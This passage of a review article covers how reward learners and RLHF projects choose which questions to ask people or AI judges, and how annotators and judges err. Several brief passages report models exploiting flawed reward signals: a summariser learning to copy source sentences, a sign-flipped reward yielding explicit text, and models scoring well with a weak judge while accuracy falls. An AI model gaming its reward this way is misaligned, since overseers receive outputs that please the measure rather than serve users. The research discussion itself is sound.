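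Some features of the design favoured question types other than comparisons. Half the flights were successes and half were failures, and it is easy to decide whether to give a thumbs-up when a craft has either landed upright or crashed. It would be harder if every flight had landed slightly off centre, a case where comparisons are supposed to help. Demonstrations required only four controls, which is much simpler than moving a robot arm with many joints. The participants were real people, but no program learned from their answers and no active learner chose the questions. Koppol and colleagues also measured participants' confidence, not their accuracy. The results therefore describe how demanding typical questions of each type are, and a learner that asked only about close cases would probably make comparisons even more demanding.

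### Letting the learner choose the type

A learner that can ask several types of question needs a common scale for their value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan provided one in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) by treating every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and a demonstration is a choice from all the trajectories a person could have performed. A comparison can convey at most one bit, while a demonstration can convey much more because it excludes many more alternatives.

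A person's choice of feedback type can itself be informative. In one simulation, a robot heads for a goal near some lava, and the person can either correct its path or switch it off. Correcting the path shows that the person prefers the new path to having the robot stop. A learner that took this into account ruled out more reward functions than one that used only the correction. The advantage disappeared when the simulated person picked the type of feedback at random. A system that decides the type for the person cannot learn from that choice.

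*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner choose which type of question to ask. The learner can ask for a demonstration, a correction of a trajectory it proposes, a comparison, or a yes-or-no judgment of one trajectory. It finds the most informative question of each type, using the same measure as Bıyık and colleagues, and then asks the best of the four. In three of four simulated tasks, it asked for a demonstration first and then moved to comparisons, though in one of these, a spacecraft task, it sometimes returned to demonstrations. The fourth task did not allow demonstrations, and there the learner asked for corrections in its first 14 to 18 queries before switching.

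On average, INQUIRE learned better than programs restricted to one type of query, and better than a method that always asks for three demonstrations before any comparisons. It did particularly well when every query had to begin from the same situation. A second demonstration would then largely repeat the first, so a program that can only ask for demonstrations soon stops learning.

The program can also take people's effort into account, but the way it does so is questionable. Fitzgerald and colleagues gave effort scores of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a yes-or-no judgment, and divided each question's information by the logarithm of its score. The logarithm shrinks the differences, so although a demonstration's score is four times a judgment's, the program penalises it only about 1.9 times as much. Suppose a demonstration would yield 2 bits and a judgment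 0.9. Dividing by the logarithms gives 0.67 and 0.56, so the program asks for the demonstration. Dividing by the scores themselves gives 0.10 and 0.18, so it would ask for the judgment.

INQUIRE's values for user effort were only examples, and they conflict with the 2021 study by Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, who all also worked on INQUIRE. Participants in that study took less time to fly the spacecraft than to compare two flights, and they preferred flying it. Yet INQUIRE counts a demonstration as twice the effort of a comparison, even in its own spacecraft task. That ratio might be right for a robot arm with many joints. A designer would have to measure the effort for each task, and perhaps for each user.

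INQUIRE's teacher was a program that always gave the best answer it could find, and the learner treated all types of answer as equally reliable. Fitzgerald and colleagues explain why this would not hold for people. A clumsy demonstration still shows roughly what the person wants, but a mistaken yes-or-no judgment conveys the opposite of what they meant. A learner that accounted for this difference would value yes-or-no judgments less, and might ask for fewer of them even though they are easy to give.

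Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared more types of feedback on a larger scale in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, again with a simulated teacher. They trained reward models on ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions. They then used each model to train agents in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. A description assigns a value to a group of similar situations and actions, somewhat like an answer to a feature query.

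When the feedback had no errors, descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally gave the best results, though demonstrations did better for a swimming robot. In three environments, some types of feedback produced agents as good as the experts trained on the true reward. For the swimming robot and the four-legged Ant, agents trained on learned rewards did much worse than agents trained on the true reward.

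The way the program produced descriptions contributed a good deal to their success. It sorted recorded moments into as many as 10,000 groups and reported the average true reward of each. A person would have to look at a typical combination of joint angles and motor commands and give it a score, which would be even harder than scoring a summary. At the three to five seconds contractors took per comparison in 2017, 10,000 answers would take 8 to 14 hours, and descriptions would surely take longer. The simulated comparisons were also unrealistic, though less so, because the program left out pairs with nearly equal rewards, which people find hardest to compare. Metz and colleagues recommend studies with people to find out what errors and biases each type of feedback brings.

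## Query selection in training language models on human preferences

Several of the researchers who trained robots and game-playing programs from comparisons in 2017 later trained language models in a similar way, but they stopped using the disagreement rule. Researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic established the approach for language models in four projects between 2019 and 2022, and they do not report using a model's uncertainty to choose what people compared in any of them.

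### How the first systems chose comparisons

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The model wrote four versions of each continuation or summary, and a person picked the best. The researchers mentioned active learning only as an option for later projects. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers "didn't have a systematic plan" for choosing the summaries, so they used whichever models seemed most useful at the time.

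*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) moved from summaries to requests that OpenAI's customers typed, and asked people to rank four to nine responses to each. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), people held conversations with a model. At each turn they saw two responses, and the conversation continued from the one they chose.

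These researchers saved annotators' time by changing the form of the question instead. Annotators spend much of their effort reading the post or request, so Ziegler and colleagues spread that effort by showing four responses at once. Ranking nine responses spreads it further, yielding 36 pairs (9 × 8 / 2). The pairs are less informative than 36 separate comparisons, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs as if they were independent, their reward model overfitted, so they trained on all the pairs from each request together.

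Bai and colleagues chose which responses people saw, aiming for quality rather than uncertainty. As a language model improves, it writes better responses than those its reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. For about five weeks, the researchers retrained their models roughly weekly and had people compare responses from the newest ones. In a controlled test, they trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons of early responses and another on the same number, divided equally among early responses, the highest-scoring of several drafts (usually 16), and responses from the updated models. People clearly preferred the second model. The choice of what people compare can therefore matter a good deal even without a measure of uncertainty.

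### Who answered, and how often they agreed

Ziegler and colleagues hired freelance annotators through Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Scale tested them by mixing in questions on which several trusted annotators had already agreed. But the model kept training while people worked, so it could learn from a careless annotator's answers before anyone noticed the problem.

Stiennon and colleagues switched to large batches for this reason and worked much more closely with their annotators. New annotators had paid training, where they saw the researchers' choices and reasons for some comparisons. They earned an hourly wage, could discuss difficult cases in a chat room, and wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates for about 40 contract jobs by testing whether they could recognise sensitive content, write good responses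 and rank outputs as the researchers did. Bai and colleagues took a lighter approach, selecting crowd workers mainly by how well they wrote in their conversations, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges.

The table shows how often two people chose the same option.

| | Agreement by chance | Two annotators | Annotator and researcher | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful stories | 25% | 38% | 44% | 62% |
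| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 25% | 46% | 38% | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 50% | 72% | 73% | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 50% | 73% | – | – |
| Bai and colleagues | 50% | – | 63% | – |

Training and close contact probably explain why the annotators in the 2020 project agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. There is less reason to credit screening, because Ouyang and colleagues also hired a group without a screening test, and its members agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened group did.

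In a study by Stiennon and colleagues, even the researchers who wrote the instructions disagreed on about one summary comparison in four. Two researchers agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from an early model and the other from a human writer, but only about 65% when both came from the same well-trained model. If each pair has a right answer and people err independently, the error rate was about 11% for the first kind of pair and twice that, about 23%, for the second. When the researchers discussed the comparisons together, agreement rose to about 95%. Many of the disagreements were therefore not fixed differences of taste, although people who discuss a comparison may also agree just for the sake of agreeing.

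Taking the majority answer of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one answer per pair, to cover more pairs. It also found that leaving out the less reliable annotators did not help, and that low-confidence answers were less useful than confident ones but still worth including.

### Why ensemble disagreement was a poor guide

A good selection rule could save far more time on text than on Atari games. Contractors in 2017 compared two Atari clips in three to five seconds, whereas Gleave and Irving (*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, 2022) allow five minutes to compare two summaries. At that rate, 100,000 comparisons would take one person about four years of full-time work.

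Gleave and Irving tested selection on stored answers from the 2020 summarisation project. Their program drew 16 pairs of summaries at random from a pool of about 93,000, chose one of them, and looked up the annotator's answer. It repeated this until it had 4,096 answers. They compared four ways of choosing:

- *Random selection.*
- *Uncertainty sampling.*
- *Variance*, the 2017 rule based on ensemble disagreement.
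- *Thompson sampling*, which picks one member of the ensemble at random and takes the example to which that member gives the highest reward.

Over five training runs, none of the other three did significantly better than random selection.

Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling kept choosing close calls, on which people's answers were nearly random. Selecting by ensemble disagreement should avoid such pairs, but it failed too. To find out why, the researchers trained a reward model on all the stored answers and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with answers sampled from those predictions, and checked whether the ensembles disagreed most where they were most wrong. Disagreement and error were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of about 0.25 for an ensemble of three models and 0.36 for one of 42.

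Their explanation is that the members of the ensemble were too similar. Each began as a copy of the same pretrained language model, with only its last layer set at random, and was then trained on its own sample of the answers. A pretrained model has learned a great deal about language, so it needs few comparisons, but its copies stay close to where they started and tend to share mistakes. The 2017 reward models did not share a pretrained starting point, so they could diverge more. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of several methods for measuring reward models' uncertainty, supports the emphasis on starting points, finding that model size and initialisation affected performance more than anything else it examined.

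The experiment left selection rules little room to improve accuracy. Even with every stored answer, a reward model of the size used in the main test predicted annotators' choices only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Choosing the best 4,096 answers could have gained only part of those 12 points. Gleave and Irving also note that the task was narrow and that a program that could create new pairs might find more informative ones than the pool contained. Because the answers were stored, the experiment could not show whether people took longer or made more mistakes on the pairs each rule selected.

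### Selection methods since 2025

Much recent work uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Instead, the reward of a response depends on how much training has changed its probability:

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

Here x is the request, y is the response, π and π₀ are the response's probabilities under the current and original models, and β is a constant. A further term depends only on the request, so it cancels when comparing two responses to the same request. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has made response A 20 times as probable as before and response B half as probable. A's reward is therefore higher than B's by 0.5 × ln(20 / 0.5), or about 1.84. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives an 86% chance that a person prefers A.

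Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use this reward to select queries in rounds:

1. The current model writes new pairs of responses to the requests in a dataset.
2. For each response, the program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the reward. It compresses this list to a manageable length, such as 8,192 numbers, and subtracts one response's list from the other's.
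3. It scores each pair by the size of this difference, with less weight on directions that earlier queries have covered.
4. It selects the pair with the highest score, marks that pair's direction as covered, and rescores the others, until it has a full batch.
5. People compare the selected pairs, the model trains on their answers, and the next round begins.

Suppose the lists contain only two numbers, no direction has been covered yet, and the differences for three pairs are (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) and (0, 0.8). The initial scores are 1, 0.91 and 0.8, so the program selects the first pair. The second pair points in almost the same direction as the first, so its score falls to 0.64. The third pair's score stays at 0.8, so the program selects it next. This rescoring stops near-copies from filling a batch, which could happen under the 2017 rule.

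The method also helps the person who answers by giving pairs of identical responses a score of zero, since their gradients are identical. However, two very different responses that are equally good can still score highly, and a person may find it very hard to choose between them. Longer texts tend to have smaller gradients, so the score would favour short responses if left uncorrected. Because people often want fuller answers, Lin and colleagues scale all gradients to the same size. This probably gives people more to read per query, which a count of labels would not reflect.

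Lin and colleagues prove that, for a simpler type of neural network, the score limits the error in the estimated difference in reward, and they argue that the result carries over to language models. They report that their method consistently outperformed existing ones across several models and datasets.

An experiment of this kind cannot rely on stored answers, because every round produces responses that nobody has compared before. Researchers need fresh judgments from people or from another model. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) used other models and came to a much less favourable conclusion about an earlier method by Muldrew and colleagues. In their implementation, the program first keeps the requests on which the language model's responses are least predictable, then takes the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward from these.

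*CoAct* (2026), which uses the same work by Muldrew and colleagues for comparison, describes the second criterion the opposite way, as a preference for pairs on which the model is least certain. This would matter to a human annotator because, if the model is roughly right, pairs with a large difference in reward should usually be easier to judge than pairs with a small one.

There are arguments for choosing close calls and for choosing pairs with large differences. In DPO, the size of the adjustment after an answer is proportional to the probability the model gave to the opposite answer. If the model predicts an even split, the adjustment is 0.5 whichever way the person answers. If it predicts one answer with 95% probability, the adjustment is 0.05 when it is right and 0.95 when it is wrong. Close calls therefore produce larger adjustments on average, which is the reasoning in *Difficulty-Based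 Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025). But on a true close call, the direction of the adjustment is nearly random. Choosing large differences makes sense only if the model is often confidently wrong.

Oh and colleagues trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to avoid harm, be helpful or follow instructions. Reward models and OpenAI's GPT-5 models gave all the answers. Active selection did not consistently beat random selection, measured by how often the judges preferred the trained model to the model it started from. In one comparison judged by GPT-5-mini, active selection did worse. Each cycle of asking and training also took about 20 times as long with active selection.

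Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained on randomly selected pairs about harm, its accuracy on standard tests fell by an average of 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another, because some training runs collapsed. With active selection, its accuracy hardly changed. Oh and colleagues think selection adds little in most cases because a pretrained model needs only small adjustments, and its own responses are varied enough that a random sample can provide them. They tested only one selection method and do not know whether the result holds for much larger models.

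The extra computing time is a serious drawback when a judge answers in seconds. It would matter less with people who need five minutes per comparison, but only if selection reduced the number of comparisons they had to make. The test does not refute *ActiveDPO*, which selects pairs differently, but it does mean that any such method should have to beat random selection, ideally in a test that uses human answers and records how long they took.

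### Paid annotators and AI judges

Supporters of active learning can reasonably argue that the earlier user studies may not apply to preference labeling. Simon's teachers had their own plans, which each question interrupted. AI judges do not get impatient, and human annotators are paid to answer questions, work through them in batches, and may not know or care how a program chose the next one.

The evidence on annoyance supports this reply. Nineteen annotators answered a satisfaction survey by Ouyang and colleagues. All were glad they had done the work, 18 found it enjoyable, and only 6 called it repetitive. The survey was voluntary, fewer than half of the team answered it, and anyone who disliked the job enough to leave probably didn't. Still, these annotators handled far more questions than Simon's teachers did, and most seem not to have minded.

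There is less evidence on fatigue. Stiennon and colleagues worried that annotators' standards might change over the project, so in most batches they included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the same early model. The share of people who preferred each kind stayed roughly constant. This makes a large change over months unlikely, but these comparisons would not reveal whether someone became careless towards the end of each work shift.

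Paid annotators can also save effort without leaving queries unanswered. Ziegler and colleagues found that for 97% of Reddit posts, their annotators preferred a summary made of the post's first few sentences to the human-written one. They suspect that some annotators looked for copied sentences as a quick way of checking accuracy. The model learned to copy, and 98% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles came straight from the source. The annotators reliably answered the queries, but their answers rewarded copying, which the researchers had not wanted.

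The same annotators had no way to raise an alarm. One night, while the researchers slept, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. Annotators had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that a mechanism like the cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which lets any worker stop production, would have prevented this. They also propose asking annotators to describe what is wrong with a summary, since two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both are real.

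Close comparisons are hard regardless of pay or batching. The best-trained people in these projects disagreed most when responses were similar in quality, and such pairs become more common as models improve. Bai and colleagues report that their reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time for early responses, 70% for the best of several drafts, and 67% for responses from the updated models. A rule that selects close comparisons would add to this difficulty. Low-confidence answers in the 2020 project were still useful, so difficult queries are not necessarily a waste. However, nobody in these projects compared the value of these queries with the extra time they take.

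AI judges come closer to the oracle than any person does. They always answer, at a predictable cost, and their answers need not change over a long series of questions. In an early example, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), an AI system supplied the feedback on harmlessness, while people continued to judge helpfulness. Oh and colleagues describe their tests with GPT-5 judges as oracle experiments.

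Reward models are one kind of AI judge, and their answers are not always right. The largest one in the project by Bai and colleagues agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. But the researchers also wrote a test case in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits that it does not know, while the other response is fluent but gets basic facts wrong, including the number of electors. The reward models gave the second response a much higher score. Other people's answers can correct a tired person's scattered mistakes, but asking a judge with a fixed weakness again doesn't help, because it makes the same mistake every time.

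Judges also disagree with one another, which makes selection rules harder to evaluate. When Oh and colleagues used a small, weak reward model as the judge, the language models they trained scored higher than the originals more than 90% of the time, but their accuracy on standard tests fell by more than ten points. With stronger judges, the same kind of training produced much smaller gains and less damage. A selection rule may therefore look good with one judge because of that judge's weaknesses.

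Human and AI judges also have to guess what the user wanted. An annotator can say which summary of a post is better, but only the person planning a trip knows whether they would give up a central hotel for a quieter one.

### Assistants that question their users

Li and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had language models ask users about their preferences in open-ended conversation. They observe that people cannot fully describe what they want. Users have to think of every case in advance to write instructions, and can react only to the examples they are given to label. A question can bring up something the user had not considered. A person who asks for fewer news stories about celebrities, for instance, may never have thought about obituaries. Li and colleagues compared these conversations with written instructions and active learning, and concluded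 that they overcome many of the problems of both.

Open-ended questions let people give answers that a label or comparison doesn't allow, such as "it depends", but they take effort to answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) cites a recent study in which clarifying questions increased people's trust and confidence but demanded more mental effort. It also cites a study of web search in which good questions led people to explore a subject more deeply, while poor ones hindered them.

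Zheng and colleagues then studied what people do after answering. They recruited 180 online participants, who each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. The assistant asked half of them two clarifying questions before making a recommendation, and gave the other half a recommendation straight away.

Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference that the user had not yet stated. In one case, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether they would rather install it themselves or have someone do it. Each person received three recommendations. One met every requirement, and the other two each broke one, for example by proposing an installation date that was too late. Participants could spot the mistake by comparing the recommendation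 with their instructions.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reading and evaluating the recommendations, asked for fewer changes, and more often accepted recommendations unchanged, including ones that broke a requirement. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher. A designer who measured only satisfaction would have concluded that the questions had no drawbacks.

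When a mistake was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about, such as installation, people accepted it more often than mistakes elsewhere and were less likely to point it out.

The 2010 evidence that Simon's questions made teachers less attentive came mainly from a few comments. The new result is firmer evidence for a related worry, that people check a system's work less after answering its questions. But teachers could see from Simon's questions what it had yet to learn, whereas people may have taken the assistant's questions as a sign that it now had everything it needed.

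The study can't show that the questions alone caused the effect, because the questions also changed the recommendations. People who had stated a preference received a recommendation that followed it, and a recommendation that gets one thing right may seem to need less checking. The same problem affects the comparison between parts of a decision, since only the parts the assistant had asked about reflected the person's stated wishes. Zheng and colleagues chose this design because assistants normally combine questions with tailored answers. Researchers could separate the effect of the questions from that of the tailoring by collecting some people's preferences on an earlier day, then giving them the same tailored recommendation without asking anything just beforehand.
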